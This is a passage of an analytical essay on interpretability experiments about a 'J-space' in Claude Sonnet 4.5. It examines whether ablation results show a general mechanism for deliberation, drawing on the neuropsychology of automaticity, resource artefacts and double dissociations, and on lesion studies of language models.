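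When the task is to detect the inserted sentence, the model might have registered a change of language when it reached the French sentence and stored that change in the J-space as a separate concept. Swapping the language's name later, at the question, would not remove that concept. The swap shows that this task doesn't depend on the language's name at those tokens, but the task could still use the J-space in some other way.

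The researchers' other experiment used eleven short passages with line breaks. To break a line in the right place, a model has to track how many characters the line contains. The researchers asked the model to continue the passage with suitable line breaks, to state the character count, or to give the first letter of the count. This time they applied the swap at every position, exchanging each count in the forties for the matching count in the sixties.

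| Task, for one of the passages | Counts in the lens | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with line breaks | None | Breaks at about the right column | Break does not move |
| State the count | At 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

(An exact swap would have given 66, so the answer was off by one.) The other passages followed the same pattern. The count hardly ever appeared in the lens when the model only had to wrap lines. It appeared most often for the first-letter question, where the model needed the number for a further step but never wrote it down.

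The swap in this experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. If the activation contains almost nothing along the J-lens vectors for the numbers, exchanging the amounts changes almost nothing, and we would expect the line break to stay where it was. The stronger evidence is that the model breaks its lines correctly even though the counts are absent from the lens, so it must be tracking the count in a form that the lens does not pick up. Swapping the language at every position, including those in the passage, would be a better test, because the concept is present in that case and the automatic task could in principle be using it.

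Another experiment supports the idea that the model can hold two separate records of one property. The researchers gave the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The word *python* rose sharply in the lens. They also measured how strongly the rest of the model represented the code as Python, using a probe (a direction that distinguishes real Python from other code) with its J-space part removed. The instruction barely moved this probe. They found the same with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. Text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations, but did not always bring the property's name into the lens. In the toy system's terms, the instruction changed the value along c but barely changed the value along a.

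A model may also use both routes within a single task, with some steps automatic and others deliberative. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, swapping the 4 or the 17 in the J-space had essentially no effect on its answer. Swapping the intermediate result 21 for 63 made 133 its top answer, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The researchers conclude that the model does the first addition outside the J-space. This fits the routing account, because adding two small numbers is a fixed and common operation, while the sum has to be available for whatever the rest of the expression requires. However, the first swaps may have had no effect because the J-lens vectors for 4 and 17 are a poor match for how the model represents those numbers. The researchers raise the same doubt about number words in another experiment.

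### From a selective deficit to a general mechanism

These experiments make the routing account plausible for a few kinds of information. The larger claim is that the J-space is a general mechanism for deliberation, and the argument for it from the pattern of losses needs several premises:

1. The ablation removed what the component contributes and did little other damage.
2. Someone sorted the tasks into automatic and deliberative by a criterion that does not refer to the component.
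3. The ablation impaired the deliberative tasks and spared the automatic ones.
4. The deliberative tasks have little in common except that each must pass an intermediate result to an operation chosen by the context.
5. The two groups do not differ in some other way that makes one of them easier to disrupt.
6. Deliberative tasks outside the test battery resemble the ones inside it.

If all six premises hold, we can reasonably conclude that the model needs the component for deliberative tasks in general and can do automatic tasks without it. Whether the component is one unified thing is a separate question. Most of the premises each rule out one of the rival explanations set out earlier: that the component is an epiphenomenon whose removal disrupted later layers, that it is a narrow part whose skill the impaired tasks share, or that it is infrastructure that the ablation only weakened.

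The swaps use the same passage for both kinds of task, which rules out differences in subject matter as an explanation, and they produce wrong answers that are too specific to be a sign of general damage. But they cover only a few questions about languages and line widths, so they can't establish that the rule holds for deliberation as a whole.

The premise about sorting works differently. If it fails, the statement that the ablation spared automatic tasks no longer tells anyone anything.

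### Is "automatic" just another word for "spared"?

Gurnee and co-authors explain in their discussion of limitations that they chose the tasks in the language and line-width experiments because the distinction between flexible and automatic was clear for those tasks. They also predict from global workspace theory that well-practised operations should be able to run without the workspace. Together, these points suggest that they had a rough idea of which tasks were automatic before they ran the swaps.

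The researchers found that some tasks don't depend on the J-space, and they call these tasks "automatic" because many of them resemble things people do without deliberate focus. They go further when they suggest defining automaticity as independence from the J-space, because no experiment could then show that an automatic task needs the J-space. If the ablation had spared translation and ruined sentiment classification, translation would count as automatic and sentiment classification as deliberative.

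In *No Space Like J-Space* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notices the same problem. He writes that the researchers "punt on an exact definition" of automatic cognition, beyond saying that it is whatever does not need the J-space. Sympathetic experts also rely on intuition. In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors say that the tasks that respond to swaps "plausibly" require flexible reasoning.

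The fourteen-task battery is the most vulnerable to this objection. The researchers describe the spared tasks as solvable by shallow classification, comparison or factual recall, and the impaired tasks as requiring recall, or free-form writing based on something the model has inferred. Recall appears in both descriptions, so a reader could not tell from them which group a trivia question belongs to. The researchers seem to have fitted the descriptions to the results.

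The objection does not affect the measurements. It is a real discovery that the model can do anything useful after such an ablation, and the list of tasks that survive is informative whatever one calls them. But if "automatic" is defined circularly, to mean only that a task survived, then calling a task automatic does not explain why it survived.

Researchers can legitimately define a thing by its mechanism once they have confirmed that the mechanism explains it. Moors (2016), in a review of research on automaticity, gives the example of water. People first identified water by superficial features, such as being clear and odourless and falling from the sky. Scientists then explained it as H2O, and redefined it that way only after a great deal of confirmation. Researchers might one day define automaticity as independence from the J-space, but they would first have to identify automatic tasks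 by other features and show that those tasks reliably bypass the J-space.

### Criteria that do not depend on the ablation

In 1977 Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider reported experiments in which people searched displays for target characters. When the targets were always the same and never served as distractors, the number of characters people had to look for had little effect on their search after practice. When characters switched between the two roles from trial to trial, the search stayed slow and effortful even after long practice. A consistent relation between stimulus and response allowed the search to become automatic.

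This consistency criterion fits the routing account closely, because a dedicated circuit could exploit a fixed relation. For a language model, researchers could estimate consistency before ablating anything by measuring, in text resembling the training data, how often the same operation follows once the text has established a certain fact. Continuing in the same language would score very high. Naming an author who wrote in that language would score low, because many other questions could have come instead. Translation would probably count as deliberative too, since the target language changes with the request, so the criterion would predict a result in the battery that otherwise seems surprising.

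The criterion might, however, class sentiment classification as deliberative, because most text that expresses a feeling does not go on to label it. Since the ablation spared this task, that result would count against either the criterion or the routing account. No such result could count against the definition based on the J-space, so that definition can't support the argument.

Agnes Moors and Jan De Houwer divided automaticity into separate features, including speed, efficiency, lack of control and lack of awareness. Psychologists disagree about which of these matter most, so anyone who calls a process automatic should specify which features they mean. Not all of these features apply to language models.

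- **Speed** has no simple counterpart, because a standard transformer runs the same number of layers for every token.
- **Lack of awareness** would bring back the circle if researchers tested it by asking the model for a report, because they built the J-lens from the model's disposition to say words.
- **Efficiency** is more promising. Researchers could give the model a second task to do silently and class the first task as automatic if its score does not fall.
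- **Lack of control** is also testable, by telling the model to withhold a response and seeing whether it can.

Gurnee and co-authors based a test of control on a method psychologists use to separate deliberate responses from automatic ones. They gave the model a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and asked it to name either the country the sentence implied or a different one. Because the context primes the implied answer, the model can give it automatically but needs control to avoid it. Across 63 such items, removing the J-lens vector for the implied concept from the earlier J-space layers barely changed how well the model named that concept when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to name the concept when it was supposed to avoid it. Disturbing the vector of another concept in the same category by the same amount had a smaller effect.

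Here the criterion predates the J-space, and the deficit occurred in the kind of task that the criterion predicts. But the result also shows that the choice of feature matters a lot, because naming is the automatic task in this test but was one of the deliberative ones in the language experiment. Removing the vector from later layers did make the model less likely to name the concept, so naming depends on the J-space at that stage, perhaps because those layers are already preparing the word.

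Research on conditioning provides another independent criterion. In their commentary, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out that people can learn without awareness that one stimulus predicts another if the two overlap in time, but need awareness if a gap of a second or two separates them. Jack Lindsey, one of the J-space researchers, adapted this for Claude. The first word of each sequence determined the last, so a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired the model's prediction of the last word across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

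The experimenter sets the length of the gap in advance, so the sorting does not depend on the outcome. The form of the answer is the same in every condition. But a longer gap may also make the prediction harder, and a damaged model might fail at the harder version regardless of what the J-space normally does.

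## Could the impaired tasks simply have been harder?

If the J-space ablation made the model somewhat worse at everything, the model would fail first at the tasks nearest the limit of its ability and could still do the easy ones. Problems with several unwritten steps are likely to be near that limit, so the ablation could produce a selective deficit even if the J-space had no special link to deliberation. The same objection applies to any single dissociation, where one ablation impairs task A and spares task B, because two tasks that differ in kind usually differ in difficulty too.

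### How even damage gives an uneven result

Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right with probability 0.99, and an ablation lowers this to 0.90 for every kind of step. Accuracy on a one-step task falls from 99% to 90%. On a six-step task, it falls from 94% (0.99⁶) to 53% (0.90⁶). The ablation appears to badly impair the six-step task and leave the one-step task nearly intact, even though it damaged every step equally.

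The retained score, R, corrects for lucky guesses but not for difficulty. If guessing earns nothing, R for a task with n steps is (0.90/0.99)ⁿ, which is 0.91 for one step and 0.56 for six.

The argument does not depend on tasks having several steps. A model chooses the answer with the highest score, and its margin is the gap between the right answer's score and that of the closest rival. Suppose a model answers two kinds of question perfectly, with a margin of 6 on one kind and 1 on the other, and an ablation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every margin. A margin of 6 is three standard deviations, so the noise overturns it about 0.1% of the time, but it overturns a margin of 1 about 31% of the time. The model's perfect accuracy before the ablation did not show that the second kind was more fragile.

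The step calculation cannot explain the most dramatic J-space result. Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from near ceiling to near zero. If accuracy fell to 4%, for example, and both steps were equally likely to succeed, each step would succeed 20% of the time, since 0.2² = 0.04. Accuracy on one-step questions with four options should then fall to about 40%, counting lucky guesses. But accuracy on MMLU, a four-option exam, stayed at or near its intact level, so the ablation did not damage every step equally.

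The margin calculation is more convincing. If the right answer has ten rivals, each with an independent 31% chance of overtaking it, it wins only about 2% of the time. If it has a margin of 6 over three rivals, it wins more than 99% of the time. These figures are rough because real rivals are not independent, but they show that one uniform disturbance could ruin performance on two-hop questions and preserve it on multiple-choice questions if the margins differed enough. Researchers can check whether they do by comparing the scores the intact model gives to each answer.

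### The resource artefact

Neuropsychologists have argued about this problem for decades. In 1975 the psychologists Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow proposed that performance depends on how much of a limited resource, such as attention or memory, a person can devote to a task. A task is resource-limited as long as more of the resource would improve performance, and data-limited once only better information would help, such as a clearer picture or a louder voice. A person could lose a lot of attention and still read a large street sign in daylight, but losing even a little could make them worse at multiplying two-digit numbers in their head.

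Tim Shallice applied the idea to brain damage in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. If an injury reduces a resource that two tasks share, the patient may fail the more demanding task and pass the other. An observer might then infer two separate systems where there is only one. Shallice called this error a resource artefact, and it is one reason neuropsychologists look for a second patient with the opposite deficit.

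John Dunn and Kim Kirsner, also writing in 1988, argued that researchers should look at how scores on two tasks vary together across several conditions. To see why, let r be the amount of the resource that survives an injury, and let f(r) and g(r) be the scores on the two tasks, both of which rise with r. If f has levelled off while g is still climbing, a moderate injury lowers only g, so damage to one resource produces a single dissociation.

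If many different injuries all reduce the same resource, plotting their scores on task A against their scores on task B should give points on a single rising curve. Two injuries that leave the same middling score on A should then leave about the same score on B. If the scores on B are very different, loss of one resource can't explain both results. The score on A has to be middling because a score at its ceiling can stay the same while B falls a long way. An ablation study can apply this test whenever it damages a model in several ways.

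### Removing either half of a hybrid model

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, tested several ablations on two small models that combine attention with a second mechanism, which keeps a running summary of the text. The second mechanism is linear attention in Qwen3.5-0.8B and a state-space model in Falcon-H1-0.5B. They switched off all of one mechanism and, separately, all of the other.

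The intact models solved 35% and 40% of the GSM8K mathematics problems. Accuracy fell to 0% in three of the four ablations and to 3% in the fourth. Because removing either mechanism had nearly the same effect, the loss is only weak evidence about what either one does. Someone who had run just one of these ablations might have concluded that the missing mechanism was the one responsible for mathematical reasoning.

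The retained scores don't support Borobia and colleagues' claim that mathematical reasoning is the most fragile ability they tested. Qwen's MMLU score fell from 48.9% to 25.0% without linear attention and to 21.4% without ordinary attention, and Falcon's fell from 56.8% to between 22% and 23% in both cases. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so R is zero or slightly negative throughout. The models lost their exam knowledge as completely as their mathematics. The mathematics score could fall further only because guessing earns nothing on free-answer questions.

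The random control has the same floor problem. Removing 18 random layers from Qwen gave an average of 19.9% over the five tests, against 20.2% for removing the 18 linear-attention layers. Both are close to the roughly 20% that a model would average by guessing on the four multiple-choice tests and solving no mathematics problems. When the ablation and the control both reduce a model to this floor, comparing them can't show whether the choice of component mattered.

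Milder damage is more informative. Borobia and colleagues also removed each mechanism from only the early, middle or late third of Falcon's layers. The table converts their results to retained scores, taking chance as 25% for MMLU and zero for GSM8K.

| Removed from Falcon-H1-0.5B | R on MMLU | R on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| State-space, early third | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| State-space, middle third | 0.64 | 0.70 |
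| State-space, late third | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| Attention, early third | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Attention, middle third | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Attention, late third | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Removing the late third of either mechanism cost the model more of its mathematics than of its exam knowledge. Two quite different components gave the same selective deficit, which is what we would expect if the pattern came from the tasks. (The researchers used only 50 mathematics problems for these partial ablations, so the smaller gaps could be partly chance.)

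In the middle third, however, removing attention left about as much of the MMLU score as removing the state-space mechanism did (0.60 against 0.64). Yet the model solved 14 of the 50 mathematics problems without the state-space mechanism and none without attention. If both ablations had reduced one general resource, the mathematics scores should have been similar too. By Dunn and Kirsner's reasoning, a difference in difficulty alone cannot explain this pair of results.

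Borobia and colleagues suggest that attention in the middle layers is critical for chains of mathematical reasoning. That is possible, but a model solving a word problem also has to find the right numbers in the text, and attention is the part of the model that retrieves information from earlier words. The comparison shows that performance on GSM8K depends especially on middle-layer attention, but not that this is because the problems require reasoning.

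### Answer format in the J-space battery

Someone who knew nothing about the J-space would have come close to predicting the result of the fourteen-task battery for Claude Sonnet 4.5 if they had sorted the tasks by whether the model selects or composes its answer. The hybrid study makes this weakness easier to see.

The difference in format could explain why performance held up on MMLU but not on TriviaQA, although both test recall of facts. On MMLU, the right answer only has to score higher than the three wrong ones listed with it, while on TriviaQA it has to score higher than anything else the model might say. Suppose damage gives each plausible wrong answer an independent 2% chance of overtaking the right one. For the same stored fact and the same damage, the right answer would stay ahead 94% of the time against three wrong answers, but only 36% of the time against fifty.

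Long answers also give errors more chances to occur. If an ablation raises the chance of a serious mistake from 0.1% to 0.5% per token, the share of 150-token poems without a mistake falls from 86% to 47%, while the share of one-token labels without a mistake falls only from 99.9% to 99.5%. A grader would probably not fail a poem for a single bad word, so the true difference between the tasks should be smaller, but scores would still fall more on poems than on labels.

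The ablation procedure may favour short answers because it exempts the intact model's ten most likely next tokens. When the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question, those ten probably include every option's letter. When it is about to write a name several tokens long, the exemption covers only candidates for the next token.

Some results count against answer length as the explanation. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero, even though their answers can be as short as "8". Ablation also impaired performance on GSM8K much more when the model answered directly with a single number than when it wrote out its working. If long answers were the main problem, writing out the working should have made the impairment worse. The number of rival answers could still matter for both two-hop questions and directly answered GSM8K.

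The comparison with Haiku 4.5 also counts against the simplest version of the difficulty explanation. The ablated Sonnet stayed near its intact level on five tasks but fell well below Haiku on seven others, which is not the pattern we would expect if the ablation had just turned Sonnet into an ordinary weaker model. A less capable model can do better on those seven tasks, since Haiku did. But Haiku's parts were trained to work together, while the ablated Sonnet's later layers were receiving vectors unlike any they had received in training. That kind of disruption might impair tasks in a different order than a lack of capability would.

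Researchers could separate the two explanations by changing the format while keeping the questions. They could add four answer options to the TriviaQA and two-hop questions, and remove the options from MMLU questions that still make sense without them. If the ablated model could then answer TriviaQA but not MMLU, the original contrast came from the format. If it still failed two-hop questions when the correct answer was among the options, the format would be a poor explanation for that failure. The comparison would have to use retained scores.

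### What the existing controls rule out

A random-direction control tests whether removing any ten directions would do the same harm. It doesn't test whether the impaired tasks were simply harder unless the control also does some harm. In Wang and Reid's experiments on three open models, removing the direction for the concept a prompt was about left between 61% and 72% of the answers unchanged, while removing the direction for an unrelated word left all of them unchanged. This shows that the concept's direction mattered. But the difficulty explanation is that a strong enough disturbance of any kind would change the answers to harder tasks first, and a control that changes no answers can't test that.

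The two versions of GSM8K are better matched because they share their problems and answers, so subject matter and answer type can't explain why written steps protect the model. A difference in difficulty can, because each written step makes the next one easier, and every extra token gives the model another pass through all its layers. The result fits the interpretation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the written steps do work the J-space would otherwise do. It fits equally well with the view that writing out the steps gives the model more margin for error, so it can withstand more damage of any kind.

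Researchers could choose between these readings by giving the model harder problems when it may write out its working and easier ones when it must answer directly, adjusting both sets until the intact model scored, say, 80% on each. If the ablation still harmed the direct answers more, the overall difficulty of the problems would no longer be the obvious explanation.

#### Naming a concept and avoiding it

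The test with implied concepts partly matches its two tasks for difficulty. Claude had to either name the concept a sentence implied, such as France, or avoid naming it. The researchers kept only items on which the intact model gave that concept a probability of at least 0.85 when asked to name it and at most 0.15 when asked to avoid it. On these items, the early-layer ablation left naming essentially unchanged but raised failures to avoid the concept about fivefold.

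The formats are also well matched, since the sentence is identical and both instructions call for a short answer from the same category. This comparison between two tasks is much fairer than the battery.

The tasks are still only loosely matched in difficulty, because a success rate of at least 85% covers a wide range of margins. A probability of 0.85 means odds of about 6 to 1, while a probability of 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1. If the model named concepts at the upper end of this range and avoided them at the lower end, avoidance would have been the more fragile task even before the ablation.

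The "fivefold" figure is also hard to compare with "essentially unchanged", because the first describes failures and the second describes successes. If naming accuracy fell from 99% to 95%, the change would look small on a chart of successes, but the failure rate would have risen fivefold. To judge how selective the effect was, we need to measure both conditions on the same scale, preferably as the change in log-odds.

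The control for this experiment, an equal disturbance to another concept of the same kind, tests the difficulty explanation better than the random directions did in the battery, because it compares two disturbances on the same task, the one that might be fragile. If avoidance failed only because it was difficult, disturbing Germany should have done about as much harm as disturbing France. It did significantly less, so avoiding the word "France" seems to depend on the model's representation of France in particular.

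Removing the vector from later layers made naming worse and avoidance, if anything, better. Difficulty alone would not explain this reversal. But if those layers are already preparing the word, the reversal has little to do with deliberation, because making "France" harder for the model to produce also makes it easier to avoid. The evidence about deliberation therefore comes from the early-layer result, which covers only one concept's vector and one kind of control and doesn't show whether the same holds for translation or sonnets.

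#### Completing a sequence across a gap

Difficulty may also differ in the other experiment borrowed from psychology. Ablating the J-space impaired the model's prediction of a sequence's last word when the gap between the first and last words was longer, but not when they were adjacent. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache give no accuracy figures or sample sizes for these preliminary results in their commentary. A fuller report would first need to establish whether the intact model predicts the last word equally well at every gap.

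The gap may also mean something different for a transformer. In the human version, the first stimulus has ended, and the person has to remember it for a second or two. A transformer doesn't have to do this, because its attention heads can attend directly to the earlier word. Dehaene and Naccache point out that all past tokens are equally available to Claude's attention mechanism. For Claude, a longer gap mainly adds other words that it might attend to by mistake. These distractors make the task harder by making the right word harder to find, even if the J-space normally helps to find it.

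Researchers could compensate for the extra difficulty of the long-gap sequences by training the model on more of them than of the adjacent ones, until it predicted the last word with the same confidence in both. They could also put the unrelated words before the pair in the adjacent condition, so that both conditions contained the same number of unrelated words and differed only in where those words appeared.

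### Matching the tasks and varying the damage

Most of these remedies involve choosing items on which the intact model does equally well. This is a sensible start, but it doesn't guarantee that ablation would disrupt the tasks equally easily. In the hybrid study, the intact Qwen model scored 74.2% on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, and 51.6% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Both offer four options, so HellaSwag was the harder test for this model. Yet removing the model's ordinary attention layers did more damage on the easier test. Its ARC-Challenge score fell to 22.7%, which is below chance, while its HellaSwag score fell to 34.1%, for a retained score of 0.34.

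That result is a problem for equating difficulty with low accuracy, because accuracy did not predict which score would hold up after ablation. This might be because the ARC-Challenge prompts contained 25 examples and the HellaSwag prompts 10, which left more text for attention to search. It would be better to match tasks on the margins of individual items, since the margin measures how much disturbance an answer can withstand before it changes.

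Matching can also go wrong by making the deliberative task too easy. If researchers simplify two-hop questions to match a one-step task, the questions may end up taking only one step. Neel Nanda's group tried to reproduce the two-hop swaps on Qwen3.6-27B and found that swapping the answer worked better than swapping the unstated intermediate. In his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were not hard enough. Many involved pairs such as France and Paris, and a model may be able to reach "Paris" by combining general Frenchness with the idea of a capital city, without first identifying France. Before using matched items, researchers should therefore confirm that changing the intermediate changes the answer.

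A dose curve avoids relying on a perfect match. Instead of comparing two tasks at one strength of ablation, the experimenter increases the strength gradually and plots the retained score for each. The earlier margin calculation shows what to expect if the tasks differ only in difficulty:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Margin of 6 overturned | Margin of 1 overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost never | 16% |
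| 2 | 0.1% | 31% |
| 3 | 2% | 37% |
| 6 | 16% | 43% |

At a standard deviation of 2, the results look like a selective deficit, but at 6 the easy task fails too. If the easy task doesn't use the component, performance on it should stay the same even when the ablation has removed everything the component contributes.

The light, medium and heavy ablations of Claude are three points on such a curve, and the five spared tasks stayed at or near their scores without ablation at all three. This is evidence against a small difference in difficulty, because a task only slightly easier than a two-hop question should have begun to fail by the time two-hop accuracy was near zero, but it doesn't rule out a large difference. The three strengths also differ only in the range of layers ablated, not in the number of vectors removed at each position. Removing more vectors at each position would extend the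 curve, although at some point it would start to cause general damage, as it tended to do in the experiment on experiential language.

The most useful comparison would be between dose curves for the J-space ablation and for random noise added to the same layers. The experimenter would increase the noise until it lowered two-hop accuracy as much as the J-space ablation did, then test the other tasks. If the noisy model could still classify sentiment and answer MMLU questions, those tasks would be robust to damage in general, which would be enough to explain why they survived the J-space ablation. If the noise ruined them along with the two-hop questions, difficulty could not explain why the J-space ablation spared them.

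## Opposite deficits, and what damaging other language models has shown

Researchers can test whether the impaired tasks were simply harder by comparing the J-space ablation with equally harmful noise. They can also look for a component whose removal has the opposite effect, leaving the model able to reason but unable to write fluently. Two ablations with opposite results form a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists have long considered much stronger evidence than a single selective deficit.

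### Why a difference in difficulty cannot explain a crossover

Suppose researchers ablate component X in a model, restore it, and then ablate component Y. The table gives invented retained scores for two tasks.

| | Silent arithmetic | Fluent writing |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate X | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Ablate Y | 0.9 | 0.2 |

On the plot that Dunn and Kirsner proposed, these two ablations lie on a falling line, while damage to a single shared resource can only produce a rising one. If ablating X had left less of that resource than the other ablation did, the writing score could not be higher after ablating X, however much harder arithmetic is than writing.

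The two ablations have to be compared on each task separately, down the columns of the table. Suppose ablating V leaves 0.8 of the arithmetic score and 0.6 of the writing score, while ablating W leaves 0.1 and 0.3. The results look opposite because ablating V hurts writing more than arithmetic, while ablating W does the reverse. But ablating W does more damage to both tasks. Damage to a single shared resource could explain this if arithmetic withstands small losses and then fails suddenly, while writing declines steadily. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria (2005) plots crossing curves like these and warns against inferring separate modules from them.

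The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea of double dissociation in 1955, while discussing evidence that damage to the temporal lobes impairs people's ability to tell things apart by sight. Showing that they could still tell things apart by touch would not be enough, he argued, because sight might just be more vulnerable to damage there. He also wanted evidence that an injury in a different place impaired touch and spared sight. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces his worry to Karl Lashley's experiments on rats. Destroying more than 15% of a rat's cortex, in any location, seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze, but destroying as much as half had no effect on a simpler maze. Losing 30% would therefore produce a selective deficit that depended on the size of the injury, not its location.

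Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was "what is needed for conclusive proof" that a function is specific to one area. Others soon pointed out that the conclusion does not follow logically. Davies argues that researchers who use double dissociations are inferring the best explanation of the evidence, as scientists do elsewhere, and that a better explanation can always replace theirs.

In his 1988 book, Tim Shallice listed several kinds of system that could produce double dissociations without separate modules. One is a topographic map, in which neighbouring places handle neighbouring values, such as pitches from low to high. Damage at opposite ends would cause opposite deficits, even though no boundary divides the map. But Shallice knew of no evidence that two lesions could produce a strong double dissociation in a properly distributed network, where every unit contributes a little to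 every task.

### What the inference assumes about damage

To learn about an intact system from a damaged one, researchers have to assume that the two are closely related. The psychologist Alfonso Caramazza called this assumption transparency. It holds that the damaged system is the intact one minus a part, and that the remaining parts keep their original organisation. Max Coltheart's version is that brain damage "can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it". A patient who finds a new way to do a task doesn't necessarily violate this assumption, because the new method may use only parts that were there before.

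Subtraction describes ablation more literally than it describes brain injury. The researcher removes a known component and leaves the model's other weights unchanged, although self-repair can still affect what the remaining components do.

A related assumption, locality, is that damage to one part leaves the others working normally. Martha Farah criticised it in 1994, arguing that when the parts of a system interact, damage to one changes how the others behave. Locality is doubtful for transformers too, because an undamaged attention head in a later layer may attend to the wrong word when an earlier ablation has altered the vector it receives. A researcher could then credit the ablated component with a job that the later head normally does.

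Neuropsychologists usually find the two halves of a double dissociation in different people, so they also have to assume that both people's minds had the same basic organisation before their injuries. Researchers who ablate a single model twice don't need this assumption, because they can restore the network after each ablation. They can also repeat an ablation many times with small random variations, which nobody can do with a patient.

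### Opposite deficits without separate modules

Five years after his book, Shallice and David Plaut published a counterexample in *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993). They trained a small network to read 40 words aloud by way of their meanings. The words came in similarly spelled pairs, one concrete and one abstract, such as "rope" and "role". They chose these categories because some people with brain damage read one much better than the other. According to Bullinaria, one patient read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, while another read 36% and 55%.

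The network had no module for either category. A direct pathway led from the letters, through ten intermediate units, to a set of units representing features of the word's meaning. A second group of ten "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units, pulling a rough or incomplete meaning towards the nearest learned meaning. Every word used both pathways. The built-in difference was that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words.

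Plaut and Shallice then removed random connections, repeating each type and size of lesion 50 times. The table shows the average share of words the network read correctly after two of these lesions.

| Connections removed | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letters to intermediate units | 52.7% | 25.4% |
| 70% of those from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4% | 42.7% |

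The lesion to the direct pathway harmed concrete words less and abstract words more than the clean-up lesion did. This is a true crossover, which the loss of a single resource cannot explain.

The deficits differed because concrete and abstract words depended on the two pathways to different degrees. A concrete word's many features activated the clean-up units strongly, so the network could often recover the word's meaning even when the direct pathway delivered a poor version of it. Abstract words had few features and got little help from the clean-up units, so damage to the direct pathway harmed them more. After severe damage to the clean-up pathway, the network lost the support it needed for concrete words but could still read many abstract words through the direct pathway alone. Moderate damage to the clean-up pathway harmed both categories about equally, so the reverse deficit appeared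 only when the damage was severe.

Plaut and Shallice checked this account by examining the undamaged network. Concrete words drove most of the clean-up units close to fully on or fully off, while abstract words left them near the middle of their range, as the account predicts. They had also predicted that the network would organise abstract words by meaning better than concrete words before the clean-up units took effect, but it organised the concrete words better.

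Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, returned to this network and looked at individual lesions as well as averages. Random lesions of the same size to the same pathway could produce either deficit, so a researcher who picked one damaged network from each extreme could report a double dissociation that arose by chance. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, showed apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route and explained them as the two tails of a bell curve.

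Bullinaria found that in small networks a single unit can matter so much that it acts as a module, and lesions produce dissociations in arbitrary directions. In larger networks these mostly disappeared, leaving single dissociations in which the network lost irregular items before regular ones. This is a good reason to distrust chance results from small networks, but it doesn't refute Plaut and Shallice's result, which holds on average across many lesions. Bullinaria accepts their result and argues that the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the two damaged places "modules".

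Neither pathway handled only one category of word. A reliable crossover shows that two components contribute to two tasks in different proportions, and it rules out the loss of a single resource as the explanation for both deficits, but it doesn't show that either component serves only one task. Similarly, the J-space could contribute to every task Claude does, and ablating it could still produce a selective deficit if only some of those tasks require its contribution.

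### How researchers choose what to damage

Researchers choose which parts of a language model to ablate, whereas a stroke damages whatever tissue depends on the blocked artery. This choice can make the model look more neatly divided than it is. If 1,000 of a model's neurons help with addition, and 900 of those also help with everything else, ablating 50 of the remaining 100 would produce a highly selective deficit. Researchers would learn something real about those 50 neurons, but the deficit would be a poor guide to how the model adds, since nine-tenths of the neurons it uses for addition are shared.

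#### Choosing by position

The simplest way to avoid this bias is to choose components without regard to what they do. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* describes an experiment that damaged five models with about a billion parameters each. Each lesion zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one of seven matrices in a single layer. Four of these matrices belong to attention and three to the MLP block. Another language model then checked 112,426 responses for symptoms taken from clinical tests of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage.

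The two kinds of lesion did almost the same amount of damage, with at least one symptom in 56.8% of responses after attention lesions and 59.4% after MLP lesions. The mix of symptoms differed more reliably. MLP lesions led to more responses that were unclear, formulaic or off topic, while attention lesions disproportionately affected fluency and produced errors resembling slips of speech. This difference went in the same direction in all five models and for 18 of the 20 prompts.

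But the difference was small. After MLP lesions, no symptom's frequency was more than about 2.2 percentage points above its average across all lesions. The result shows that which matrix is damaged affects how a model's language breaks down, but it is far from a case where one ability survives while another disappears.

#### Choosing by the effect on one answer

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* describes a search at the opposite extreme. The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a sandwich, and looked for attention heads whose removal made the answer resemble the speech of people with aphasia. They had trained a classifier to recognise two types: Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's aphasia, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. They ranked heads by the effect of removing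 each one, removed them in that order until the classifier gave the desired type a probability above one half, and then restored any whose removal was unnecessary.

The search reached its target in 54 of 66 attempts. On other prompts, however, lesions selected to produce Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia reproduced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. These tests contradict the idea that the models have separate circuits for grammar and for meaning, which the search results alone might suggest.

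The lesions still did broad harm, and seemed selective only when judged by the answer that guided the search. Across all the successful lesions, the median score on 15 short comprehension and repetition questions was 4, compared with 8.5 for the same models intact. The lesions also damaged factual knowledge. On two subjects from the MMLU exam, the log-probability of the correct answer fell by a median of 0.89, which cut its probability to about 41% of its original value.

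#### Choosing by importance for a task

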